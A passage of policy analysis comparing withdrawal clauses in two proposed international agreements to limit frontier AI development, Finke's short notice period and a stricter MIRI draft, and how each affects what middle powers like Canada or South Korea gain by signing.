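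The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider finished. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A middle power that builds outside an agreement to get invited in could therefore give existing members a reason to withdraw.

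The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no treaty with such demanding terms, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

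These exit rules affect what a program is worth in a trade. Under Finke's terms, a middle power could sign without giving up its program for good, but the superpowers would offer less in return for a promise that might last only a few months. Under MIRI's terms, the promise would be worth more, but a state could not recover its program if the others broke their promises. The same clause would formally bind the United States and China, but in practice they would be much harder to disarm than Canada or South Korea, which would have to buy most of their replacement chips from abroad.
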